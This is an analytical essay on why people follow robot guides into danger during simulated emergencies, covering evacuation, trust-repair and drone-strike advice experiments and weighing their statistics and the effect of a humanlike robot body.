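These intervals account only for chance in which students took part. They don't account for the possibility that people behave differently in a headset than in real life, and testing more students in the same simulation would not solve that problem.

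### Whether the fire and the shooting gave different results

The reported 59% is a single rate for both emergencies, so the separate rates could be nearly equal or very different. If the same number of students faced each emergency, 60% could have followed the robot towards the fire and 58% towards the gunman, or 79% and 39%.

There are reasons to expect some difference between the shooting and the fire. Hiding can be a good response to a gunman but is usually a terrible response to a fast-growing fire, so students in the shooting had more safe choices. The danger was also easier to see coming in the fire, because participants could watch the smoke thicken, while a person who hears shots may not know exactly where they are coming from. It is hard to say which would matter more.

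An experiment of this size could detect only a fairly large difference. If 100 students with a working robot faced each emergency, the two rates would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. A true difference of 10 points would reach significance only about three times in ten. The gap between the robots would also be very uncertain within a single emergency. With 50 students for each robot, a 20-point gap in the fire would have a confidence interval of about 1 to 39 points.

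### The link between liking robots and following them

Hong gives no figure for how much more often students who felt warmly towards robots followed one into danger, so the link could be weak. For example, if the researchers split the 200 students with a working robot into a warmer half and a cooler half, and 66% of the warmer half followed compared with 52% of the cooler half, the difference would just reach statistical significance. More than half of the cooler group would still have followed the robot into danger.

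A student's rating from before the emergency can help predict whether they will follow the robot, but a rating from afterwards could partly result from following it, because people may prefer to think well of a robot they have just followed through a burning building. 홍 describes the liking as the students' usual attitude, which suggests that the researchers were interested in an opinion the students already held when they arrived.

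Another reason for caution is that the team could have looked for many possible links. Holbrook and colleagues described their analysis in 2023 as exploratory. They planned to search for anything that predicted following, using records of how close people stayed to the robot, where they looked, how much they moved their heads and how they rated the robot. If researchers test twenty unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one link that isn't real. The team knew this and said it would preregister any promising findings and try to replicate them. Hong doesn't say whether the link with liking had been through that process by 2026.

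The comparison between the robots is less vulnerable to this problem. The team had planned it since at least 2022, and by 2023 it was saying that people in its earlier physical experiments had followed the robot more when it was humanlike. The researchers therefore had good reason to expect this result before they saw the data.

### What the powered-down group can establish

Everyone in the powered-down group avoided the fire, which shows that students took the danger seriously and could save themselves. It also makes the working robot's effect unusually easy to estimate, because nearly every student who followed a robot into danger would have reached safety if it had switched itself off instead. Assuming that students were assigned to groups at random and that each group had 100 people, the working robots increased the share of students heading into danger by at least 50 percentage points.

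That figure compares a robot that calls people with one that gives up, rather than with no robot at all. In the 2023 version, the robot told the students in its final announcement that the danger was real and that they could expect no more help. Someone alone in a building might have spent longer wondering what the noise was. The perfect score could therefore be slightly better than people would manage without a robot.

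Wagner and colleagues considered adding a control group without a robot guide, to compare how long people took to get out. Another useful group would have a robot that stayed on but said nothing. Some students might wait for instructions, and the delay could be dangerous even without bad advice.

### What would show the effect of the errors

The reported figures cannot show whether the robot's two wrong turns affected the 59% result, because that depends on how many students would have followed a robot that made no mistakes. If that share were also 59%, the errors had no effect, but if it were 95%, they kept more than a third of the students from following the robot.

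To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed a group whose robot completed the tour without a mistake and then gave the same bad directions in the emergency. The 2023 design had no such group, and 홍 describes none in the 2026 study. The powered-down group can't serve as this comparison because its members also saw the errors.

The Georgia Tech experiment of 2016 did include this comparison. *The Development of Overtrust* reports that the robot failed in half of the demonstrations and succeeded in the rest, before the researchers filled the building with smoke and set off the alarm.

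To detect a modest effect by adding a group whose robot made no errors, the UC Merced study would have needed many more participants. If 69% of people followed a faultless robot and 59% followed one that had got lost, the researchers would have needed about 360 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than took part in the whole study. Groups of 100 would have been enough to detect a much larger effect.

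### Whether people would follow a human guide as often

The results also don't show how much students' willingness to follow the guide depended on its being a robot. They might have been just as willing to follow a human guide who had got lost twice. In that case the finding would still be important, but it would apply to guides in emergencies generally. If only 20% had followed the human, that would be strong evidence that people forgive robots for errors they would hold against a person.

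Neither the 2023 design nor 홍's account includes a human guide. More students followed the robot that looked more like a person, but this trend may not extend to actual people. RoboThespian, the humanoid robot in the earlier versions, is still obviously a machine, and people may interpret a machine's mistake differently from a person's. They may take a human guide's wrong turn as a sign that the guide doesn't know the building, but see a robot's as a glitch that has passed.

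A fair comparison with a human would be awkward to set up in virtual reality, because participants might see a simulated human as just another character in the program. The researchers would probably need an actor who met each participant in the laboratory and then appeared inside the headset, as the physical robot did. The actor would also have to make the same wrong turns and use the same words as the robot.

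### Following a robot while doubting it

Even a precise rate of following would be imperfect evidence of overtrust, because people can follow a robot while doubting it. There is some evidence that they do. According to *The Development of Overtrust*, participants in the 2016 experiment followed the robot even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way.

The laboratory has recorded doubt separately from obedience in a different kind of experiment. In one of the 2024 studies of decisions about whether to kill, Holbrook and colleagues asked 135 people to judge whether a target was an enemy or an ally and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants chose and rated their confidence again. Someone who changes their answer and is still 90% confident has probably been persuaded, while someone whose confidence falls from 90 to 40 has gone along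 with the robot without really believing it.

Participants gave ratings before and after the emergency but not during it, so the ratings don't show what they were thinking as they walked past an exit. The later rating is especially hard to interpret because participants already knew how the robot's plan had turned out.

A doubtful follower may also be acting reasonably on what they believe. Suppose a student thinks the robot has a 40% chance of knowing a safe way out, but that they have only a 30% chance of finding one alone. The student then has a reason to follow the robot, even if they doubt it. Their biggest mistake may be underestimating themselves, since students in the powered-down group found safety without help. Warning them that robots make mistakes would do little good, because they already think this one is probably wrong.

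This explanation works less well for students who could see a way out. In the 2023 version, participants could see bystanders running through a door, and following them would take little confidence in one's own sense of direction. Overtrust becomes much more plausible if a student looked at such a door and then followed the robot past it, but a student who never noticed the door didn't choose the robot over it.

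The headset's eye tracker could help separate these cases. Holbrook and colleagues planned to examine whether fear kept people from noticing exit signs, and whether time spent looking at the signs or at the robot predicted following. Hong reports no such results from 2026. The 59% would be much stronger evidence of overtrust if most followers had looked straight at an exit before passing it than if most had kept their eyes on the robot.

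## Why seeing the robot fail did not stop people from following it

Ten years before the UC Merced result, engineers at Georgia Tech found the same behaviour in a real building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in their main test followed a robot during a staged fire, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

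### The Georgia Tech fire

Paul Robinette, who ran the experiment for his doctorate, described the robot in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). It had a red base with four wheels, a lighted sign that read "emergency guide robot" and two arms holding illuminated wands. A hidden researcher steered it. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. It went there efficiently for 13 of the 26 volunteers, but for the other 13 it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

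While the volunteer was reading, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had never used that exit, and it had no sign, unlike the door they had come in by.

Following the robot was more defensible here than in the UC Merced study. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had entered through, and the robot pointed them to another way out, with no flames or gunman in that direction. The experiment shows that people still followed a robot that had circled the wrong room twice when its advice was otherwise plausible, but not that they would have followed it towards something that could kill them.

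The group that saw the robot make errors was also small, with 13 people. If the errors had lowered the true rate of following from 100% to 80%, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow. A large effect like the ones described below is very unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

The team expected the robot's errors to affect whether people followed it, and had to explain why they hadn't. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) consider whether people thought the robot's performance on the way to the meeting room was irrelevant to how it would perform in a fire. They point out that most participants had noticed the mistake and followed anyway, but those participants may still have thought it irrelevant. Some participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen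 and smelled the smoke without feeling in immediate danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot, so the robot's earlier performance could not affect their decision.

When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. The researchers suspect that these people inferred their trust from having followed the robot. If so, their answers are poor evidence that they still trusted the robot after its errors.

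### Errors made during the emergency

Since ordinary navigation errors had made no difference, the researchers tried worse failures on 16 more people. In some sessions the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In others, during the fire, it wrongly pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* list three conditions: an immobilised robot with five participants, incorrect guidance with six, and a broken robot, which by subtraction had the other five.

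Robinette told WUSF that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two stood beside it without heading for either exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. All 26 people in the main test had followed, so the follow-up tests account for everyone who didn't: 11 of the 16 followed, two stood still and three left by the front door. (The 2018 paper counts 27 of the 29 people who saw any failure as following or standing by the robot, while Robinette's totals give 26.)

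The Christian Science Monitor quotes the team's conclusion that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that persuaded people not to follow the robot. Even then, at most two of the six people whom the robot directed to the dark room left the way they had come in. The groups were too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but all five people who didn't follow were in the follow-up tests. If the tests had made no difference, this would have happened by chance only about five times in a thousand.

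An error during the fire should count for more than an earlier one because it is easier to recognize as a reason not to follow the robot. When the robot points at a pile of furniture in the dark, the person can see that the instruction is bad. To use an earlier wrong turn against the robot, the person has to remember it and decide that it is evidence of how well the robot can handle a fire.

The UC Merced robot made two wrong turns on the tour and then failed again in the emergency. The Georgia Tech result suggests that its behaviour in the emergency put off more people than the wrong turns did, and that some of the 41% who refused to follow it would have done so if it had led them somewhere that merely looked unfamiliar.

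### The same errors in an online test

The Georgia Tech engineers had good reason to be surprised, because navigation errors had deterred most people from following the robot in their online experiments. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had volunteers steer through a simulated office on their own computers. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. The volunteers then read on the screen that there was a fire alarm and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a marked one was about as far away.

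After efficient guidance, 71% followed the robot. After the detour, 24% did.

| Experiment | Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after navigation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, main test | Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Georgia Tech, online test | Simulated office on a screen | 71% | 24% |
| UC Merced | Virtual reality with a fire or a gunman | No such group reported | 59% |

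The online errors closely resembled the physical ones and also came before the emergency, so neither the kind of error nor its timing can explain why one group ignored the errors and the other did not. Time pressure alone cannot explain it either, because the online participants had a countdown in front of them. The two obvious remaining differences are that people in the building had smoke and a blaring alarm around them and that the robot was physically there.

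A robot's physical presence may matter a good deal even without danger. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video from another room. In the 2023 fire-alarm experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, about 95% of participants followed a physical robot. When nearly everyone follows, there may be few undecided people whom an earlier mistake could dissuade.

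The UC Merced rate falls between the physical and online rates for a robot that had made errors, and using a headset is arguably somewhere between being in a building and looking at a computer screen. This is only weak evidence that the setting affected the rates, because the danger, the robots and the participants also differed. But the online result does show that people can become less willing to follow a robot after seeing it take wrong turns.

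### A robot whose mistakes made people warier

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) seems to conflict with the evacuation experiments. It examined how people react when a robot makes mistakes in conversation. Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. According to News Arena India, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants but stayed motionless with others.

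The researchers measured brain activity, oxytocin levels, participants' trust ratings, and how they responded to the robot's advice. Trust ratings fell for both versions of the robot when it made errors, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*. With the expressive version, activity also rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to reason about other minds, and oxytocin rose with it. The researchers interpret the rise in oxytocin, often thought of as a bonding hormone, as a sign of vigilance towards a partner who is making serious errors. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* adds that this rise predicted lower trust and that the robot would influence people's behaviour less.

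The evidence for the general effect of errors is stronger than the evidence for the extra penalty for being expressive. Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes the extra penalty as an exploratory result. If the 50 people were split about equally, each version had around 25, enough to detect a large difference reliably but not a moderate one. Topoglu and colleagues also ran checks that varied the order of the conditions, so that tiredness or boredom late in a session would not be mistaken for distrust. They report that these checks supported the pattern, though only slightly.

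People can be suspicious of a robot and still do what it wants. Wagner and colleagues describe a robot that asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen of them identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of those 15 let it in. This gap between suspicion and action can be only part of the reason the Pepper study and the evacuation studies had different results, because the Pepper study measured action too. Its participants relied less on the robot's advice after it made errors, whether or not it used gestures.

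The findings conflict less once we consider what each study compared. The Pepper study measured how much less people relied on a bad adviser than on a good one. The UC Merced study reported no error-free group, so its 59% may already be lower than the rate for a robot that made no errors, in which case the two studies agree. The conflict with the physical Georgia Tech experiment is more serious, because that experiment compared good guidance with bad and found no change.

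The type of error probably explains part of that. Pepper gave bad advice, and the researchers then measured whether people took its advice. The Georgia Tech robot got lost on the way to a meeting, then offered to help during a fire, with a lit sign identifying it as a robot for fire emergencies. A person could think it was bad at finding meeting rooms but had a reliable evacuation plan stored. But the online participants saw a robot with similar signs make similar errors, and most of them chose not to follow it.

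Pepper's participants judged the robot's advice while it was still making mistakes. That timing also makes their situation more like that of the people whom the Georgia Tech robot pointed towards a dark room.

People can easily reject a robot's illogical suggestion and rely on their own opinion when nothing bad happens if they are wrong, but someone in a smoky hallway needs a plan immediately. In one of the Georgia Tech team's online maze experiments, where people earned a bonus for getting out quickly, many kept using a robot they said they no longer trusted, because they considered it better than no guidance.

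Danger is the most obvious remaining difference and may well be the most important, but people can overlook a robot's errors without it. Wagner and colleagues also cite work by Salem and others in which people carried out a robot's odd requests whether or not it had made mistakes beforehand, with no emergency involved. The best reading is that errors do make people trust a robot less, but that this loss of trust changes what they do mainly when the error is recent and relevant and they can see an alternative.

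### Whether admitting a mistake restores trust

The UC Merced robot admitted its mistakes after getting lost, which could in itself have regained people's trust. Researchers call this trust repair, meaning anything a robot does after an error to try to regain trust, such as apologising, promising to do better or explaining itself.

Robinette and colleagues examined this directly in their online test. After taking the long route to the meeting room, the robot showed a message in a speech bubble. Some participants saw an apology ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") or a promise to do better as soon as they arrived. Others saw nearly the same words during the emergency, when the robot asked them to follow it again. Another group saw only "This exit is closer" during the emergency.

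When the robot apologized or made a promise right after its error, people were not significantly more likely to follow it than when it made the same error and displayed nothing. During the emergency, all three kinds of message raised the rate of following close to that of a robot that had never made an error. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so people were responding to the words.

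The researchers suggest that a promise about "this time" is a commitment, while a promise about "next time" is worth little because next time may never come. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, looked further into why timing mattered, and memory seems to be part of the reason. A chart in Wagner's slides shows trust at about 23% after an early message and 70% after a late one. When the session included only a small survey, the figures were 33% and 58%. This makes sense if the smaller survey shortened the wait before the emergency. People would remember an early apology better, which would make it more effective, but they would also remember the error better, which would make a late apology less effective. The gap narrowed but did not close, so forgetting cannot fully explain why timing mattered.

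There are two reasons to be cautious about the 2015 result. First, the difference between early and late messages was significant for promises but not for apologies, so the evidence that timing matters is much stronger for promises. Second, the researchers excluded 29% of otherwise valid participants because they could not later identify the robot's message. People who ran for the marked exit had less chance to read what the robot displayed during the emergency, so they were probably more likely to fail this check. Excluding them would make late messages look more persuasive than they were.

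If the online result holds in virtual reality, the UC Merced robot's admission probably did little to restore trust, assuming it came at the time of the wrong turns. But it could have helped indirectly, by showing that the robot could tell when it was lost. When the same robot later says "follow me" without saying it is lost, a participant might reasonably conclude that this time it knows the way.

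Robinette told WUSF that robots should tell people when they have made a mistake and whether to trust them in future, so that people would trust them less when they ought to. An admission could lower trust by suggesting that the robot is unreliable, or raise it by suggesting that the robot is honest. Testing this would require a group whose robot got lost and said nothing about it.

Explanations can also win people back, and they don't have to be good ones. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran an online simulation in which a robot led people in a figure of eight around some office cubicles before reaching a meeting room. In the emergency that followed, a simulated crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. The two exits were equally far away. About 60 people saw each message:

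| What the robot said in the emergency | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| Nothing (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| "...because I am a robot?" | 25% |
| "...because I am an emergency robot?" | 32% |
| "...because I know the closest exit?" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence. The false claim about the closest exit nearly quadrupled the rate of following. Participants had just watched the robot take a ridiculous route, yet many still believed what it said about distances. A longer explanation, in which the robot described its camera and its knowledge of the building's exits, persuaded no more people than a single sentence and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

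In these messages, the robot talked about its current advice without mentioning its past mistake, so the experiment tested persuasion more than apology. It is still relevant to trust repair because an observer would see the same thing in both cases, a robot that fails, speaks, and is followed again. The group whose robot stayed silent came from an earlier experiment with the same set-up, so comparisons with it are a little weaker than comparisons among the four messages.

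*Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026), from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that clear explanations and consistent enforcement increase people's trust in robots with authority. An evacuation robot has roughly this kind of authority, but explanations and consistency don't make it better at finding an exit. Repairing trust after an error helps people only if the cause of the error has been fixed. Otherwise, it leads them to trust a robot they were right to doubt.

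### How much two wrong turns should change someone's mind

Someone could have taken the robot's two errors into account and still followed it, if the errors revealed little about whether it knew the emergency route. A calculation with invented numbers shows how widely the conclusion can vary depending on how much the errors reveal.

Suppose a student starts the tour 80% sure that the robot knows the way out in an emergency. The odds that it knows are then 80 to 20, or 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells the student to multiply these odds by

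(chance of the error if the robot knows the route) ÷ (chance of the error if it does not).

Suppose a student starts out 80% sure that the robot knows the emergency route, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a robot that knows the route has a 30% chance of making each error, and one that doesn't has a 60% chance. Each error then halves the odds, so after two errors they are 1 to 1 and the student is 50% sure.

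Another student might think that getting lost on a tour has little to do with knowing the fire exits, and put the chance of getting lost at 50% for a robot that doesn't know the exits and 40% for one that does. Each error now multiplies the odds that the robot knows the way by 0.8. After two errors the odds are 2.56, so even after taking both mistakes into account, the student is still about 72% sure that the robot knows the way.

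The calculation treats the errors as independent. If both came from the same fault, such as an outdated map of one corridor, the second should count for less. Correct turns are evidence too. If the 60% and 30% apply at every junction, a robot that doesn't know the route has a 40% chance of turning correctly, and one that does has a 70% chance. Two correct turns would then bring the first student's confidence that the robot knows the route back up from 50% to about 75%. A participant who remembered a mostly successful tour could therefore reasonably have had quite a high opinion of the robot.

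A robot that knew the route would seldom lead people past a visible exit that others were using to escape. Suppose it would do so 10% of the time, perhaps because it knew of some danger outside, while a robot that didn't know the route would do so 50% of the time. Seeing the robot pass the exit would then divide the odds that it knew the route by five, a bigger change than the two wrong turns together produced for either student.

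| | Errors reveal a lot (60% against 30%) | Errors reveal little (50% against 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tour | 80% | 80% |
| After one wrong turn | 67% | 76% |
| After two wrong turns | 50% | 72% |
| After the robot passes a working exit | 17% | 34% |

Even a student who had forgotten both wrong turns would drop from 80% to 44% on seeing the robot pass the door.

The student also has to compare the robot with the door. Suppose a robot that knows the route always gets people out, and one that doesn't gets them out 30% of the time by luck. The more trusting student, who sees a 34% chance that the robot knows the way, should then expect about a 54% chance of reaching safety by following it (34% plus 30% of the remaining 66%). The door is the better choice if it offers more than a 54% chance, and a student who has just watched several people run out through it has good reason to think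 it does.

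## How a humanlike body and liking the robot affect following

In the UC Merced study, 69% of students followed the humanoid robot and 49% followed the less humanlike one. Both robots made the same kind of mistakes and led students towards the same danger, so a student who judged them only on their record should have trusted them equally. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size is uncertain. A humanlike body can explain only this gap, since nearly half the students followed the less humanlike robot too.

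### What a humanlike body suggests

People often treat machines as if they had minds. Holbrook and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on simulated drone strikes, draw on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and others that people do this more when they don't understand how a machine works, when they need to make sense of it in order to deal with it, and when they want company. A student in a burning building with an unfamiliar robot meets all three conditions.

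A humanlike shape strengthens the tendency to follow a robot, because people credit agents that look human with more humanlike mental states. If the robot seems to have a mind, a student may assume that it has noticed the fire and is taking it into account, and that it is generally capable. A person who can hold a conversation can usually find a door, but a robot's speech and navigation can come from separate software, so talking well is poor evidence that it knows the building.

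A body can also suggest good intentions. According to 홍, the 2026 study's researchers think that the instinct to lean on others becomes a trap once people regard a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. People who see a robot this way would presumably assume it has a reason for walking past an exit. UC Merced's profile of the laboratory similarly says that participants often see the robots as social partners rather than tools.

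Politeness could have the same effect without any belief about the robot's mind, and a face and arms may be enough to make people polite.

Students' ratings of the robots could help distinguish these explanations. If a humanlike body increases following by suggesting competence, students should rate the humanoid robot as more intelligent before the emergency, and the gap in following should mostly disappear among students who rated the two robots equally. If students follow out of politeness, the gap should remain among those students, but shrink if the robot tells them to go on without it. The ratings the team collected in 2023 would suit this test.

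A humanlike body might also reduce the effect of mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike emotion in its face and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error, apparently because its reaction showed that it understood what had happened. The humanoid robot at UC Merced could have gained trust in a similar way when it admitted to being lost. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, did not find this benefit for the expressive Pepper, but its nods and gestures seem to have been part of its ordinary conversation and may not have shown any awareness of its errors.

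### What else differed between the two robots

RoboThespian, the humanoid robot in the earlier versions of the simulation, is 1.75 metres tall and has legs and moving fingers. A projector inside its head produces a face that can change expression. Emergie, its counterpart in 2022, was small and moved on wheels. If the 2026 study used these two or a similar pair, the robots differed in much more than how human they looked.

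Height alone could matter, because a robot as tall as an adult is easier to keep in sight when people are running past. Speed could matter too, because a slow guide gives people more time to notice an exit. The method papers don't specify whether the robots shared a voice or moved at the same pace. The humanoid robot may also have looked more expensive, and a student could reasonably guess that a more sophisticated machine has better software. That would make students more likely to follow it even if none of them treated it as a person.

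Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the robots still differ in every way the designers didn't control. Comparing one humanoid robot with one plainer robot also shows only which of those two robots people follow more. To draw a conclusion about humanlike robots in general, researchers need several of each kind. The laboratory works with several other robots, so it could do this. UC Merced says its researchers found people significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, but doesn't say how many robots the finding covers.

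Virtual reality makes a cleaner test fairly easy, because researchers could give every robot the same height, voice and speed and change only the face. They would have to drop the opening meeting with a physical robot, or build one to match each virtual body. They would also need more participants. About 90 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, but if the face accounts for only half of that gap, they would need nearly 400 per group.

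### The drone-strike experiments

Holbrook and colleagues had already separated some of these features in the 2024 study, where a robot advised people on whether to fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with no pause between them. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

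In each round, participants chose an answer and rated their confidence, got the robot's opinion, then chose and rated again before deciding whether to fire. The robot agreed with them in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, regardless of the right answer. It turned towards the photographs as if studying them, but it could not process images. It also told participants that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

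To encourage participants to take the decisions seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that civilians would die if enemies escaped, so that participants could not protect the innocent simply by never firing.

The first experiment took place in the laboratory with 135 people, mostly young women. For 66 of them, the robot was a physical RoboThespian about two metres away, and for the other 69, it was a life-sized projection with the same words and gestures. In the second experiment, 423 adults in the United States, with an average age of 42, took part online and saw one of three robots on their own screens.

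| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct, after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

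Random advice does harm when people are usually right. If someone is right 72% of the time, a robot that disagrees with them at random will be wrong in 72% of those disagreements. In the online experiment, people did worse than chance after hearing the robot disagree.

UC Merced reported in its release that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but this applies only to rounds when the robot disagreed. People almost never changed an answer the robot had supported, so the loss over all 12 rounds was roughly half as large, about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

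People who changed their answer when the robot disagreed were often unsure to begin with. In the laboratory, average confidence in the first answer was 49 out of 100 when people changed it and 66 when they kept it. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterward. Among online participants who changed theirs, confidence rose slightly, from 50 to 54. Most people who changed their answer seem to have followed the robot for lack of a better idea, without being firmly convinced that it was right.

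### A physical robot and a talking box

The physical robot didn't change people's decisions detectably more often than the projection did, though people rated it as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale) and slightly more alive. With 135 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. Each person heard the robot disagree six times. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 7 percentage points if all those decisions were independent, and about 17 if each person always reacted in the same way. The real margin lies between these, so an advantage of 20 points would probably have shown up.

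The online experiment varied the robot's appearance and its conversation. The first robot was the animated humanoid from the laboratory. The second was a motionless machine with cameras, but it had the same voice and replies, such as thanking people for changing their minds. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but during the task it showed its opinion only as text.

| Robot | Rated humanlike (1 to 5) | Rated intelligent (1 to 5) | Answers changed after it disagreed |
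|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Talking machine | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| Machine showing text | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike conversation modestly increases trust, largely regardless of the robot's body. The two talking robots provide the best test of shape because they used the same voice and words. The machinelike one did one point better than the humanoid, so a humanlike shape had no visible benefit.

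Even the evidence for conversation is fairly weak. The humanoid's lead over the machine with text was 2.8 points, which is smaller than the margin of error of at least 4.5 points. The statistically significant result came from a model that compared how much more often people changed their answers after disagreement than after agreement, so part of it could reflect what people did when the robot agreed with them. In decisions about firing, the humanoid's advantage was of borderline significance, and the talking machine had no significant advantage.

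### Why form might matter more in an emergency

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people trust a robot when its features seem to suit the task. A box with cameras looks as well equipped to recognise a photograph as a humanoid does, so a face adds little trust. A humanlike robot might seem better suited to guiding a frightened person through a crowd. This is plausible, but a wheeled robot could also look well suited to patrolling corridors and knowing the exits. The researchers could test the idea by asking students, before any emergency, how well suited each robot seemed to guiding people.

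A simpler possibility is that the robots in the drone study barely differed in how humanlike they seemed. The ratings of the most and least humanlike robots differed by only 0.31 on a five-point scale. If people hardly saw the humanoid as more human, they had little reason to obey it more. In the virtual emergency study, students probably met a physical robot and then toured two buildings with its life-sized double, which should have made any difference in form much more noticeable. The drone study didn't compare physical robots with different forms, because everyone who met a physical robot met the humanoid.

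The choice was also different. Participants in the drone study had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, so advice from almost any source could change their decision. In the 2023 version of the emergency, a student who walked past exits that bystanders were using needed a stronger reason to stay with the robot. Faith in a companion or reluctance to abandon one could have been that reason. Changing an answer on a screen is also much easier than leaving a guide.

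Mental strain is a less convincing explanation. Holbrook and colleagues cite evidence that it takes mental effort not to treat machines as human, and they suggest that people have less effort to spare in an emergency. But strain should make the plainer robot seem more human too, which could narrow the gap between the two robots. Strain would better explain why 49% followed the plainer robot than why another 20% followed the humanoid.

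The weak contrast between the online robots is probably the most important reason, since the ratings show it directly. Form may also matter less in emergencies than the 20-point gap implies. If the true gap is near the bottom of its range and the robots' height or speed produced part of it, the two studies are nearly consistent.

### Whether a virtual body has the effect of a real one

All of the students followed a virtual robot during the emergency, so a physical humanoid could have a different effect. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis to compare physical robots with virtual, filmed or on-screen versions. There was no significant difference in how humanlike people found the robots, how strongly people felt that they were in the presence of a social being, or how engaged people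 were.

Across 11 results from 642 people, the average correlation for humanlikeness was −0.01, where 0 would mean that it made no difference whether the robot was physical. The 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.15 makes a large average effect unlikely. The six results from virtual reality were much less precise, with an interval of −0.38 to 0.34. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain, so a physical body may matter in some settings and not in others. These results don't settle whether it matters in an evacuation.

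The meta-analysis by Esterwood and colleagues didn't examine trust or obedience. An earlier one that they discuss, by Roesler and others, found that physical robots had stronger effects on objectively measured outcomes, but not on self-reports. Following a robot is observable behaviour, so this result is a reason to test the gap with physical robots. Esterwood and colleagues didn't find the same pattern for engagement, the only one of their three outcomes that any studies had measured objectively.

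### What would show that liking causes following

The general fondness for robots that 홍 links to following can't easily explain the gap between the two robots. If the researchers assigned students at random, both groups should have had about the same number of robot enthusiasts. Fondness could still have affected which students followed, or made some of them especially responsive to the humanoid robot.

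A robot's body could also affect how much students liked that particular robot. In the 2023 version, students rated how likable their own robot seemed. If they liked the humanoid more, and liking a robot made them more likely to follow it, this could explain part of the 20-point gap in following. If, for example, each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the chance of following by 5 percentage points, students would have to rate the humanoid four points higher to produce the whole gap, which seems unlikely. The three online robots in the drone study did not differ significantly in likability.

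A student who seems to follow a robot out of affection may be following it because they think it is intelligent. In both drone experiments, people who found the robot likable tended to find it intelligent too, and those who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Participants also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own, at 3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale in the online experiment. However, people gave these ratings only after all 12 rounds, so deferring to the robot may have raised them.

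To show that liking causes following, researchers would have to change how much people like the robot. Every student could get a robot with the same body, errors and directions. For a random half, it would chat pleasantly during the tour of the first building and remember their names. For the others, it would be polite but dull. If students liked the friendly version more without thinking it any more competent, and more of them followed it, liking would be the most likely cause.

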